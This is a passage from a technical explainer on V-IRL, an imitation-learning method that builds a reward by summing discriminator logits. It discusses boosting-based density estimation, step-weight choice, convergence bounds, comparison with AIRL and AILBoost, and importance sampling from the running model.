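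Freymuth and colleagues expect this separation to allow large policy updates. Their automatic search for good settings gives mixed support, selecting 162 policy updates per round for a ten-component policy but only one for a single-component policy. They kept the competing methods at one or five updates per round because more made training unstable.

### Three options by hand

In a three-option example of the update, an expert picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The starting model is uniform, and every discriminator is ideal.

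The first-round logits are log(0.6/0.333) ≈ 0.588 for A, −0.105 for B and −1.204 for C. Multiplying each starting probability by the exponential of its logit gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the model matches the expert after one round.

To imitate a discriminator that achieves only part of the correction, add each logit at half weight instead:

| Rounds completed | Running model (A, B, C) | Logits of the next ideal discriminator | Forward KL |
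|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.588, −0.105, −1.204 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 0.473, 0.334, 0.193 | 0.238, −0.108, −0.657 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.539, 0.320, 0.141 | 0.107, −0.066, −0.341 | 0.011 |

B's probability rises slightly in the first round even though its logit is negative, because C loses so much that normalisation leaves B with a larger share. Only differences between logits matter, so the sign of a single logit doesn't determine whether an option gains or loses probability.

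The difference between the logits of A and B halves every round, from 0.69 to 0.35 to 0.17. In the cumulative reward, the same difference grows from 0 to 0.35 to 0.52 and approaches log 2 ≈ 0.69, the true value for an option the expert picks twice as often. After many rounds, the newest discriminator gives A and B nearly the same logit, as GAIL's discriminator does at the end of training. The sum retains the difference because it includes the discriminators from earlier rounds, when the policy still needed correcting.

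Suppose option A is no longer available, as when an obstacle blocks the most popular route. The expert's true reward is log 3 ≈ 1.10 higher for B than for C, so the maximum-entropy model picks B 75% of the time. With the reward recovered after two rounds, the gap is 0.82 and the model picks B 70% of the time. After ten rounds, it would pick B almost exactly 75% of the time, whereas an agent trained only on the next discriminator's logit would choose between B and C almost at random.

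The 75% figure depends on assuming that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, in which removing one option leaves the ratio between the others unchanged. If B were a slight variation on A, an expert who lost A might well switch to B far more often than under this model.

In the two-round reward, every gap is three quarters of its true size. This is harmless if the agent only needs the best remaining option, but it can matter when someone adds a second reward. Suppose C saves fuel worth 0.9 on the same scale. Under the true reward, B leads C by 1.10 before fuel is counted, so B is still the better option. Under the two-round reward, B's lead is only 0.82, so the fuel saving makes C the better option. Dai and Du recommend combining rewards in this way, for instance by adding terms for a destination and for obstacles to a learned model of plausible robot trajectories. They caution that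 success depends on the accuracy and relative scales of the parts.

### What the later rounds correct

Grover and Ermon prove the one-round result for any distribution. If the discriminator is ideal and its logit has full weight, the updated model equals the true distribution. V-IRL uses later rounds only because real discriminators are not ideal. A discriminator that outputs one half for everything has a logit of zero and leaves the model unchanged. An imperfect but informative discriminator gives what they call a "direction of improvement".

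Suppose the first logit is log(p(x)/q₀(x)) + e(x), where e(x) is an error. The running model is then proportional to p(x) exp e(x), and the ideal second logit is −e(x) plus a constant. The second discriminator is therefore trained to correct the first one's error, and if it succeeds, the error cancels out of the sum. An error that no later discriminator can detect stays in the reward.

Some errors come from a discriminator that is too simple. In the three-option problem, suppose the first discriminator can separate A from the rest but has to give B and C the same logit. At full weight, the best discriminator of this kind moves the model's probabilities for A, B and C to 0.6, 0.2, 0.2. Suppose the next can only separate C from the rest. It moves the model to 0.675, 0.225, 0.1, which corrects C's probability but makes A's wrong again. If the two kinds keep alternating, the model reaches 0.600,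 0.296, 0.104 after five rounds. Neither kind alone could express the expert's preferences, because each has only two different outputs for three options, but their sum can. Freymuth and colleagues describe this as each added discriminator giving the reward more capacity.

Other errors come from having too few samples. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that ratio estimates from classifiers often become severely inaccurate once the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeds about 20 nats (the natural-log units used here). They demonstrated this with a very narrow Gaussian and a broad one, using 10,000 samples and a classifier of the right form with only one parameter to fit. The estimate was still far off, and reducing the error linearly took exponentially more samples. Distributions over 50-step trajectories reach 20 nats with an average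 mismatch of only 0.4 nats per step.

Rhodes and colleagues propose a remedy that closely resembles V-IRL's sum. They create a chain of intermediate data sets between the two distributions, train one classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the ratios, which is the same as adding the logits. In V-IRL the running models serve as the intermediate distributions, since each φₜ equals log(qₜ₊₁/qₜ) up to a constant.

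Rhodes and colleagues, however, interpolate between samples so that neighbouring data sets overlap from the start, whereas V-IRL's first discriminator has to compare the expert with q₀ across the whole gap. If its logit is useless, the second round is no easier than the first. But each V-IRL discriminator compares the running model with the expert's demonstrations, so it has a chance to correct the errors of all the earlier ones. Each of Rhodes and colleagues' classifiers is trained only on its own pair of data sets, so it isn't trained to correct the others' errors.

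Poor overlap is still an open problem. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) calls it a central challenge, and *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists classifiers over intermediate distributions among recent remedies.

One reason Freymuth and colleagues give for their method is that estimating a ratio is easier than estimating a density. Arenz and Neumann explain the usual argument, which is that the ratio is simpler to learn because two densities determine their ratio but can't be recovered from it. That argument is much weaker for V-IRL, where qₜ is known up to a constant, so the ratio p/qₜ also gives p up to a constant. A better reason is that once the running model is close to the expert, the log ratio is small and nearly flat, so a network can learn it more easily than the full log density. This helps in the later rounds but not in the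 first.

None of this guarantees that the process converges at a useful speed. *Boosted Density Estimation Remastered* (Cranko and Nock, 2018) proves convergence rates for a related procedure, assuming that every classifier is at least a weak learner.

### Comparison with AIRL and maximum-entropy IRL

AIRL and V-IRL both rest on the identity log p(x) = log q(x) + logit(x). V-IRL learns the logit and adds it to a log density it already has, whereas AIRL learns log p(x) directly. AIRL's discriminator subtracts the policy's log density from the network's output, so the network has to represent log p(x). Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proposed this in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, and noted the advantage that the ideal network is the same for every policy. In V-IRL the ideal logit changes every round, so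 the method has to keep the old logits.

The subtraction has a drawback when the expert uses routes that the policy has not found. Suppose that on such a route the expert's log density is −3, the policy's is −30, and AIRL's network outputs −10. The discriminator's logit is then −10 + 30 = 20, so it already classifies the demonstration correctly with near certainty. The loss there is about two billionths, and training barely raises the −10 towards −3. If V-IRL's running model also outputs −10, the next discriminator's target logit is −3 + 10 = 7. A fresh discriminator with a logit near zero has a loss of about 0.69 on that demonstration, which gives it a strong training signal. Freymuth and colleagues suspect that AIRL's weak signal on such routes is why their adaptation of it to mixture policies gave lower rewards to routes its policy had not explored.

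The table compares the three methods in their basic forms, with a linear reward for maximum-entropy IRL.

| | Maximum-entropy IRL | AIRL | V-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | One weight per feature | One reward network | The starting density and every discriminator |
| What it trains each round | The weights, then a new optimal policy | The same network, then the policy | A discriminator to add to the sum, then the sampling policy |
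| Capacity of the reward | Fixed by the choice of features | Fixed by the size of the network | Grows with each round |
| Needs the policy's density? | No, if it computes the normalising constant exactly | Yes, inside the discriminator | Yes, for the importance weights |
| Cost of one reward evaluation | One weighted sum | One pass through a network | One pass per discriminator, plus log q₀ |

The last row describes the drawback of the added capacity listed above it. The discriminators in one of Freymuth and colleagues' tasks had four layers of 256 units, or roughly 200,000 parameters each. After fifty rounds, the reward would have about ten million parameters, and every evaluation would need fifty forward passes. That's manageable for small networks, but it would noticeably slow down a planner that scores millions of candidate trajectories, or a system whose discriminators process images.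 A single larger network might reach the same accuracy with less computation. The argument for the sum is that nobody has to choose the size in advance, and that each new discriminator trains on whatever error is left.

Storing the reward also makes it possible to handle new situations after training. *Inferring Versatile Behavior from Demonstrations by Matching Geometric Descriptors* (Freymuth, Schreiber and colleagues, 2022) returns to retraining one discriminator and does not learn a reward function. To handle new task configurations, such as a moved target, its method describes trajectories by their distances to key points, so that one discriminator can evaluate all configurations. But it fits a separate policy for each configuration while the discriminator is still training, so it needs the list of test configurations in advance.

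## Choosing the starting model, the step weights and the stopping point

Freymuth and colleagues add every logit at full weight, allow any starting density, and stop when the process has converged. Researchers in density estimation had already studied these choices. Tu (2007), in *Learning Generative Models via Discriminative Approaches*, modelled textures and faces by starting from a reference distribution and repeatedly training a classifier to tell real examples from the model's own samples. Each classifier's density ratio then multiplied the model. Grover and Ermon generalised this by raising each ratio to a power α between 0 and 1, and they describe Tu's algorithm as the special case in which every α is 1. In logarithms, the weighted update is

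log qₜ₊₁(x) = log qₜ(x) + α φₜ(x) − log Zₜ

This literature calls the approach boosting, a general name for building a strong model from weak ones, each correcting the mistakes of those before it. The vocabulary is confusing for readers who think in terms of rewards, because adding logits multiplies density ratios and is therefore called "multiplicative boosting", while "additive boosting" means averaging densities. For example, if the model gives probability 0.4 to a route the expert never takes, averaging in a perfect model at weight ½ still leaves 0.2, whereas adding a logit of −10 for that route at weight ½ leaves less than 0.005.

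### The starting model

The starting density q₀ must give some probability to every trajectory the expert might take, because no finite logit can raise a probability of zero. Beyond that, the theory allows any choice, but log q₀ stays in the reward. In regions without demonstrations or model samples, the discriminators have no data, so the reward is log q₀ plus whatever the networks happen to output. A uniform start adds no reward difference between such regions. With a standard Gaussian start, log q₀ is 12.5 nats lower at a point five standard deviations from the centre than at the centre itself. This penalty may be useful for discouraging strange trajectories, but it isn't evidence of what the expert prefers.

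*NRGBoost* (Bravo, 2024) uses the same kind of sum for tabular data, with decision trees in place of neural networks. The starting model is a mixture of 90% a product of marginals and 10% a uniform distribution. The product of marginals gives each variable its observed frequencies and treats the variables as independent, while the uniform part keeps every probability above zero. Bravo found that the exact proportions hardly mattered.

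For trajectories, the independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the expert in the five-step planning task uses only two routes, up at every step or down at every step, equally often. Each step goes up half the time, so the product of marginals gives equal probability to all 32 routes. The forward KL is log 16 ≈ 2.77 nats, the same as for a uniform start, and the discriminators have to learn all the dependence between steps.

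Cranko and Nock suggest starting from a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian on every data point. It is easy to sample from and already close to the data. With few demonstrations, though, the estimate has a spike at each one, and a discriminator trained on the same demonstrations is unlikely to remove the spikes. It is therefore better to train the discriminators on demonstrations that the estimate did not use.

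### What one weighted step guarantees

Write the logit as φ = log(p/q) + e, where e(x) is the discriminator's error. Cranko and Nock prove that after a step of weight α,

KL(p‖q_new) ≤ (1 − α) KL(p‖q) + α [log(average of exp e over p) − (average of e over p)]

The term in square brackets is zero if e is the same everywhere, and positive otherwise. It equals the forward KL the model would have after a step at full weight. By the bound, a partial step therefore leaves a KL no higher than the weighted average of the KLs for no step and for a full step.

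With a perfect discriminator, the bracketed term is zero and the KL falls to at most 1 − α times its previous value. Grover and Ermon had proved only that the KL does not rise. In the three-option example with weights of one half, the KL fell about fourfold per round, while the bound guarantees only a twofold drop. It fell faster because the log error halves each round and, close to the target, the KL is roughly proportional to the square of that error.

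The bound doesn't help in choosing α, because it is a weighted average and is therefore always lowest at α = 0 or α = 1. Suppose the discriminator in the same example is overconfident and outputs logits three times too large. A full step from the uniform start gives the options probabilities of 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004, and raises the KL from 0.201 to 0.385. A half step gives 0.703, 0.249 and 0.048, and lowers the KL to 0.035, well below the bound of 0.293.

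The exact reduction in forward KL, which appears in Grover and Ermon's proof, is more useful:

gain(α) = α · (average of φ over p) − log(average of exp(αφ) over q)

It needs only samples from the expert and the model, and one trained discriminator is enough to try many weights. In the overconfident example, the gain is highest at α = ⅓, which exactly undoes the exaggeration. For very small α, the gain is approximately α times the difference between the average logit on the expert's samples and the average on the model's. A discriminator that gives the expert's samples higher logits on average than the model's therefore improves the model at some small enough weight, even if adding it at full weight makes the model worse.

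### How many rounds are enough

Cranko and Nock turn this into a count of rounds by assuming that every discriminator is at least slightly better than chance. Let B be the largest absolute value the logit can take. The discriminator has one "edge" on the expert's samples and another on the model's:

μ = (average of φ over p) / B and ν = (average of −φ over q) / B

The weak learning assumption is that there are fixed positive numbers γP and γQ such that μ ≥ γP and ν ≥ γQ in every round. If a discriminator only ever outputs +B or −B, an edge of 0.2 means that it is right 60% of the time on that class. The weight for the round is

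α = min{1, (1/2B) · log((1 + ν)/(1 − ν))}

so a discriminator with a larger edge gets more weight, and one with larger logits gets less. For ν = 0.2 and B = 2, the weight is about 0.10. Under these conditions, the forward KL is at most ϱ after T rounds if

T ≥ 2 (KL(p‖q₀) − ϱ) / (γP γQ)

Suppose the starting KL is 2 nats, the target is 0.1, and both edges are 0.2. Each round then removes at least 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02 nats, so (2 − 0.1) / 0.02 = 95 rounds are enough to reach the target.

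The 2018 proof contains an algebra slip. It needs the condition exp(2B) ≤ 1 + μB, which no positive B satisfies, but states it with a 2 in place of the 1. A shorter argument repairs the result and improves it. Between −B and B, the curve exp(αφ) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Averaging that line over q gives √(1 − ν²) when the cap on α does not apply. Substituting this into the gain formula shows that a round removes at least

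(μ/2) · log((1 + ν)/(1 − ν)) − ½ log(1 − ν²)

For edges of 0.2 this is 0.061 nats, so 32 rounds are enough. The same figure holds when α reaches its cap if B is at least 0.203. With smaller logits, a capped step can achieve much less, and neither count applies.

The assumption cannot hold indefinitely, because no classifier can distinguish the expert from a model that matches it. If both edges are 0.2, the probability of some set of trajectories must differ by at least 0.2 between the expert and the model. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is then at least 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 nats. A KL target of 0.1 nats is therefore consistent with these edges, but a target of 0.05 is not.

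Another of Cranko and Nock's theorems gives a geometric rate, on the extra assumption that the logits do not understate the log ratio on the expert's samples by too much. The resulting guarantee isn't always better. Suppose B is 1 and, on those samples, the first discriminator's logits average 0.2 while the true log ratio averages 2. The theorem then guarantees the same target only after at least 418 rounds.

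These results assume exact averages. Cranko and Nock also prove a version for edges estimated from samples, but it guarantees slower progress. With edges of 0.2, 95 rounds and 95% confidence, this version requires more than 14,000 expert samples. The AIRL experiments used 50 demonstrations per task. The theorems explain why weak discriminators can add up to a good model, but they don't guarantee the quality of a reward learned from a typical set of demonstrations. They also give a reason to prefer a few strong discriminators, since every round adds a network that must be run each time the reward is evaluated.

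### How the errors combine

Let δₜ = log qₜ − log p be the running model's log error, ignoring constants. The round-t discriminator outputs −δₜ + eₜ, the ideal correction plus its own error. Adding α times this to the running model gives

δₜ₊₁ = (1 − α) δₜ + α eₜ

At full weight, δₜ₊₁ = eₜ, so only the last discriminator's error remains, however poor the earlier ones were. The earlier networks must stay in the sum because the last one learned to correct their total. The recursion assumes that each discriminator trains on exact samples from the running model, which V-IRL's weighted samples only approximate.

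A smaller step weight removes the model's starting error more slowly but averages the discriminators' errors over several rounds. The table applies when the weight is constant and those errors are independent between rounds and equal in size.

| Weight α | Rounds needed to remove 90% of the starting error | Long-run noise, relative to one discriminator's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 58% |
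| 0.1 | 22 | 23% |

Assuming that the discriminators' errors are independent is optimistic in IRL, because every round uses the same demonstrations. If every discriminator makes the same error e, the recursion settles at e whatever the weight. For example, if the expert happened not to take some route in the 50 demonstrated trajectories, every discriminator learns that the route is unlikely, and averaging them does not correct this. Small weights mainly reduce errors that change from round to round, such as those from random initialisation or a fresh batch of model samples.

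### Weighting rules in practice

Grover and Ermon ran the four-Gaussian test described earlier with 1,000 training samples and ten repetitions. Multiplying in discriminators trained with cross-entropy gave a test loss of 4.42, compared with 4.64 for averaging. Discriminators trained with a loss based on the Hellinger distance gave an even lower test loss, 4.35. Multiplying in further generative models, trained on reweighted data, gave 4.58.

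The advantage over averaging also appeared on six benchmark data sets. When the base was a simple mixture model, a single discriminator improved it on all six, while averaging always made it worse. On a data set of road accidents, the discriminator lowered the loss from 42.23 to 34.51. These losses depend on an estimate of the normalising constant, which could make the product look better than it is. On the same data, however, accuracy at predicting one variable from the others rose from 84.0% to 90.4%, and this measure does not depend on the constant.

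They also tried three rules for setting the weights. "Unity" gives every model a weight of 1, "uniform" gives each of the T + 1 models (including the base) a weight of 1/(T + 1), and "decay" gives the t-th model a weight of 1/2ᵗ. With discriminators, the uniform rule's estimates got worse as the number of rounds grew. One problem appears after a single round with a perfect discriminator. The total is then ½ log q₀ + ½ (log p − log q₀) = ½ log p, which ranks trajectories correctly but halves every reward difference.

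Grover and Ermon found decaying step weights the most stable and expected them to work well elsewhere, though possibly with slower convergence. By the recursion, however, the model never fully converges, because a fraction ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × … ≈ 0.29 of the starting error remains even with perfect discriminators. If the starting model is uniform, every reward difference therefore levels off at 71% of its true size. That may be acceptable for a density model used for only a few rounds, but it would distort a reward that a designer later combines with other rewards.

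Cranko and Nock's neural networks have unbounded logits, so the formula for α does not apply, and they used α = ½ in most of their experiments. In one experiment, they tried ten evenly spaced weights and kept the one that gave the lowest training loss. On two-dimensional data, the discriminators' accuracy fell towards one half as the model improved, as it should. Deeper networks reduced the lowest KL divergence by more than 70%, while doubling the width helped little.

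In Cranko and Nock's experiments on a mixture of eight Gaussians, the sum of discriminators came close to the true loss, then began to overfit after the fourth round, with results that varied widely between runs. AdaGAN, which averages generative models, also overfitted but varied much less. Its weights shrink in proportion to 1/t, and Cranko and Nock conclude that shrinking weights would probably suit their method too. Under the recursion, the weights must not shrink too fast if the error is to approach zero. Setting α = 1/(t + 1) in round t meets this condition, because the share of the starting error left after T rounds is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero.

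Bravo instead searches for the weight that most increases the training likelihood, then multiplies it by a fixed factor tuned between 0.01 and 0.5. Each tree divides the data into regions. For each region, it outputs the ratio of the data's probability to the model's, minus one, which approximates the log of the ratio when the ratio is close to one. If the ratio never exceeds R, any weight below 8χ²/R² is guaranteed to raise the training likelihood, where χ² measures the mismatch between data and model across the regions.

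This guarantee is very cautious. Suppose the data splits 60/40 between two regions and the model splits 50/50, so that χ² is 0.04. With R = 2, the proof's recommended weight is 0.04, which guarantees a gain of 0.0008 nats. A full step would gain about 0.020 nats, nearly all of the possible gain. Searching for the weight finds these larger steps, and the shrinkage then limits overfitting. With up to 200 trees, Bravo's model predicted California house prices with an R² of 0.850, compared with 0.849 for XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree method trained only to predict the price.

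### When to stop

At convergence, the ideal logit is zero everywhere and the discriminator does no better than guessing. On balanced classes, its cross-entropy loss is then log 2 ≈ 0.693. A convergence check has to use held-out demonstrations, because a flexible network can memorise a few dozen trajectories and classify them perfectly even if the running model already matches the expert.

Freymuth and colleagues give no numerical criterion for convergence. In their experiments with Gaussian mixtures, they report the average of the best and the final iteration to allow for instability, so the choice of iteration could affect the quality of the reward. After training a discriminator, one can use the gain formula to estimate gain(α) for a range of weights on held-out demonstrations and fresh model samples, then add the discriminator at the best weight, or stop if no weight gives a gain clearly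 above the sampling noise. This also catches an overconfident discriminator, which can be accurate even when a full step would damage the reward.

Any such rule is less reliable with a small test set. An accuracy of 60% is two standard errors above chance if there are about 100 test trajectories, half from the expert and half from the model. With 20, it could easily be luck. A discriminator may also fail to beat chance because it is too simple to detect the remaining difference between the model and the expert. Trying a different architecture before stopping takes little extra effort and guards against this.

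Bravo instead bases the stopping point on how well the model predicts one variable from the others on validation data, because measuring the likelihood gain on that data would require drawing extra samples from the model. For trajectories, the equivalent would be to hide one action in a held-out demonstration and compare the reward of the trajectory under each possible replacement. This needs no normalising constant over all trajectories.

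However, a model can predict one variable well and still fit the rest of the data poorly. On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics data set, Bravo's model predicted the target variable with an AUC of 0.974, close to XGBoost's 0.987. AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. A separate classifier distinguished the model's samples from real data with an AUC of 0.993. Imperfect sampling may explain some of this, but a discriminator that successful would normally be a reason to continue.

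### Boosting policies instead of rewards

*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the averaging form of boosting to imitation. Its method, AILBoost, keeps a collection of policies with weights that add up to one. At the start of each episode, it picks one at random according to the weights and follows it until the episode ends. The collection's state-action frequencies are therefore the weighted average of the individual policies' frequencies.

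In each round, a discriminator compares the expert with the whole collection of past policies, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy on the discriminator's output. The new policy gets weight α, and all older weights are multiplied by 1 − α. With α = 0.2, the newest policy has 20% of the weight, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. The discriminator applies the same weights to data from past policies when it trains. The discriminator in discriminator-actor-critic instead weights all of the agent's stored data equally.

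AILBoost learns a mixture of policies, and no single policy in it needs to imitate the expert. For example, if the expert turns left half the time and the mixture currently does so 60% of the time, the discriminator rewards right turns. The new policy may then turn right almost always, which moves the mixture towards 50%. As the mixture approaches the expert, the discriminator's output goes to zero, as it does in GAIL. AILBoost doesn't keep a running total of earlier discriminators, so if an obstacle later blocks a route, it has no reward from which to plan a new one.

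AILBoost had better overall scores than discriminator-actor-critic, behaviour cloning and two other methods on five simulated control tasks, with three random seeds each, and it matched the expert with a single demonstration. The gap was largest on the hardest task, keeping a humanoid standing, where one of the strongest competitors failed completely. On two tasks with camera images and ten demonstrations, AILBoost did as well as discriminator-actor-critic or better. Too few discriminator updates generally hurt performance. With more policy updates per discriminator update, AILBoost learned more slowly but still reached the expert's level.

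## Drawing samples from the running total

AILBoost's weighted average of policies is easy to sample from. V-IRL multiplies densities instead, and sampling from their product is not as simple.

Each round still needs samples from this product, because the new logit has to estimate log(p/qₜ), the correction missing from the total. If the discriminator compared the demonstrations with plain samples from the sampling policy q̃ₜ, it would learn log(p/q̃ₜ), and adding that to log qₜ would give log p + log(qₜ/q̃ₜ). For example, if a route has probability 0.4 under the running model and 0.1 under the policy, its reward ends up log 4 ≈ 1.39 too high, even with a perfect discriminator.

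A program can easily sample from a Gaussian by drawing standard noise, then stretching and shifting it, but a sum of networks only assigns a number to a trajectory that already exists. The standard way to sample from such a density is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It makes small random changes to a trajectory and accepts or rejects each one by comparing densities, so the unknown normalizing constant cancels. Finn and colleagues warn that when the density has several separate peaks, MCMC can take arbitrarily long to produce a diverse set of samples. In the planning task, a chain on one route would have to pass through very unlikely paths to reach another. It would also have to evaluate every stored network at each step and start again whenever the total changed. Cranko and Nock left efficient sampling in high dimensions as an open problem.

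### Fitting a Gaussian mixture with VIPS

Arenz, Zhong and Neumann (2019), in *Trust-Region Variational Inference with Gaussian Mixture Models*, describe an improved version of VIPS, the method that V-IRL uses to fit its sampling policy. Minimising the reverse KL from the mixture to the running model is the same as maximising

(average of log qₜ(x) over the mixture's samples) + (entropy of the mixture)

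This is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with the cumulative reward. One pass of the basic method has four steps:

1. Draw samples from each Gaussian and evaluate the cumulative reward at each sample.
2. For each Gaussian, add the log of the probability that the sample came from it and not from another Gaussian in the mixture. This penalises a Gaussian for covering a region that others already cover.
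3. Fit a quadratic function to the adjusted reward near the Gaussian. The exponential of a quadratic has a Gaussian shape, so the best new Gaussian follows from a formula, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the old one.
4. Set each mixture weight in proportion to the exponential of the Gaussian's average adjusted reward plus its entropy.

The limit in step 3 keeps the Gaussian where the quadratic is still a good approximation. For example, if the Gaussian has mean 0, the target has mean 2 and both have standard deviation 1, an update with a limit of 0.5 nats moves the mean only to 1. The method multiplies the limit by 0.8 after an update that makes the objective worse, and by 1.1 otherwise.

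Step 4 weights the peaks that the mixture has found in proportion to their probability. If one Gaussian fits a route with 60% of the running model's probability and another fits a route with 30%, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. The four steps provide no way to find the remaining 10%, so the full method also adds Gaussians, centred on past samples where the target density is high compared with the mixture's. Arenz and colleagues found that choosing the sample with the largest gap in log density can fail, because with a heavy-tailed target the gap keeps growing with distance from the mixture, even where the target density is negligible. They cap the advantage a sample gains from distance and vary the cap, so that some new Gaussians cover distant regions and others refine known peaks.

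Arenz and colleagues report samples as good as those from leading MCMC methods with up to a thousand times less computation. Part of the saving comes from storing old samples with their target densities. This suits a cumulative reward particularly well, because updating a stored value after a round takes one pass through the newest network instead of through all of them.

Freymuth and colleagues used sampling policies with one or ten Gaussians on tasks with up to 50 peaks. They expected these policies to miss some of the running model's peaks.

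### Reweighting the policy's samples

V-IRL corrects for the policy's imperfect fit by giving each of its samples the weight

w(x) ∝ qₜ(x) / q̃ₜ(x)

in the discriminator's loss. The unknown normalising constant drops out if the program divides the weights by their total.

With a finite batch, a few large weights can dominate. Effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

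The effective sample size equals the number of samples N if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single sample carries all the weight. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) shows that for large N it approaches N/ρ, where ρ is the average squared weight after scaling the weights to average one. If the policy and the running model are Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means m apart, ρ = exp(m²), so the usable share of the samples approaches exp(−m²).

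| Distance m between the means | Usable share | Effective samples out of 8,000 | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 2,943 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 147 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 1 | 90 |

Small errors add up over a trajectory. If the policy is off by 0.3 standard deviations at each of 50 independent steps, then m² = 50 × 0.09 = 4.5, and only 1.1% of the samples are usable.

The last column gives a less pessimistic threshold. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions about exp(KL(qₜ‖q̃ₜ)) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. This is a minimum, and accuracy can improve slowly as more samples are added. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) derives an error bound whose main term shrinks as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of samples, so halving that term takes 16 times as many samples.

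A policy that acts well can be a poor source of samples for the next discriminator. The required sample size depends on the forward KL from the running model to the policy, whereas VIPS minimises the reverse KL. In the earlier example with steering peaks at −3 and +3, the narrow Gaussian on one peak had a reverse KL of only 0.69 but a forward KL of 35.3, so reweighting would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ samples. The wide Gaussian that steers into the tree had a forward KL of 1.11, so three samples would reach the threshold.

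Effective sample size doesn't reveal this. If the running model has two equal, well-separated peaks, one for each route, and the policy reproduces only one of them exactly, every sample gets the same weight and the effective sample size is 100%. The discriminator is then trained on demonstrations from the other route but no model samples from it. Its logit for that route keeps rising during training, even if the running model already has the right probability, and the excess is added to the reward. A later round can correct this only if it has samples on that route.

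### Drawing half the samples from a kernel density estimate

Freymuth and colleagues therefore draw from an equal mixture of the policy and a kernel density estimate p̃ of the demonstrations:

μₜ(x) = ½ q̃ₜ(x) + ½ p̃(x)

Sampling from the kernel estimate means picking a demonstration at random and adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation equal to the bandwidth. The weights become qₜ(x)/μₜ(x). If the kernel estimate is accurate in the two-peak example, samples on the missed route have weight 2, samples on the other route have weight ⅔, and the effective sample size is 75%. The discriminator now has model samples on both routes.

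Guided cost learning also adds demonstrations to its samples, but it reuses the demonstrations and has to estimate their density, so a poor estimate biases the weights. When samples are drawn from the kernel estimate, their density is known exactly, so a poor estimate makes the weights more variable but does not bias them in the same way. Freymuth and colleagues also point out that the single Gaussian that guided cost learning and AIRL used for this density fits poorly when the expert takes many routes.

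Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, explains why such mixtures work. If a share λ of the samples comes from the target distribution, no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the usable share is at least λ. He generally used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values for harder problems, so V-IRL's share of one half is at the cautious end. However, V-IRL reweights the samples toward the running model, which the kernel estimate resembles only once the running model is close to the expert. Until then, the policy has to cover the places where the running model wrongly puts probability, because the kernel estimate has no samples there.

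If the bandwidth is too small, a sample from the policy that lands between the estimate's spikes can get a huge weight. If it is too large, many kernel samples fall outside the expert's routes and get weights near zero. On the two-dimensional task, Freymuth and colleagues used a bandwidth of 0.215 from Silverman's rule, a standard formula. On the five-step planning task, an automatic search chose 0.136 for V-IRL and 0.864 for their adaptation of AIRL. The angles for "up" and "down" are 1.29 radians apart in that task, so V-IRL's kernel estimate keeps the two peaks separate, whereas the AIRL adaptation's estimate merges them into one hump. This difference matters when comparing the two methods' rewards.

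High dimensions make this compromise much harder. For n demonstrations in d dimensions, Silverman's bandwidth scales as n to the power −1/(d + 4), so halving it takes 64 times as many demonstrations in two dimensions, 512 times as many in five, and about 10¹⁶ times as many in fifty. A wide bandwidth leaves few usable samples in high dimensions. If it equals the standard deviation of a Gaussian peak, the usable share of the kernel samples is 75% in two dimensions, 49% in five and 0.08% in fifty, even with unlimited demonstrations. Freymuth and colleagues had 8,000 demonstrations for tasks of two and five dimensions. Their remedy suits those tasks, but a 50-step robot trajectory with several joints would need a different density model, such as one fitted to a lower-dimensional description of the trajectory.

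### When the classes do not overlap

If the expert and model distributions barely overlap, a discriminator can separate their samples almost perfectly without learning the density ratio, even when the samples from the running model are exact.

Suppose the model's distribution is a Gaussian centred on 0 and the expert's is a Gaussian centred on 10, both with standard deviation 1. The true log ratio is 10x − 50. With 1,000 samples from each, almost certainly none will fall on the wrong side of x = 5. Logits of 5x − 25 and 20x − 100 also classify nearly every sample correctly with great confidence. The samples provide little evidence for one slope over another, so regularisation and the length of training largely determine the slope, and with it the size of every reward difference.

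Telescoping density-ratio estimation, the chain of classifiers that Rhodes and colleagues proposed for this problem, builds its intermediate data sets from random pairs of samples, x₀ from one distribution and xₘ from the other:

xₖ = √(1 − αₖ²) · x₀ + αₖ · xₘ

with αₖ rising from 0 to 1. For discrete data, it takes some coordinates from one sample and the rest from the other. The classifiers share most of a network and have separate final layers.

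On a very narrow and a broad Gaussian, the chain was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier was with 100,000. On correlated Gaussians, it stayed accurate up to 80 nats in 320 dimensions, although there each classifier had the same quadratic form as the true log ratio.

An experiment on images of handwritten digits shows that a better starting model q₀ can provide much of the improvement that would otherwise require a chain of classifiers. With a Gaussian start, the chain reduced the loss from 2.01 to about 1.35 bits per dimension, while a single classifier barely reduced it. With a strong neural density model as the start, the single classifier reached 1.10 and the chain 1.09.

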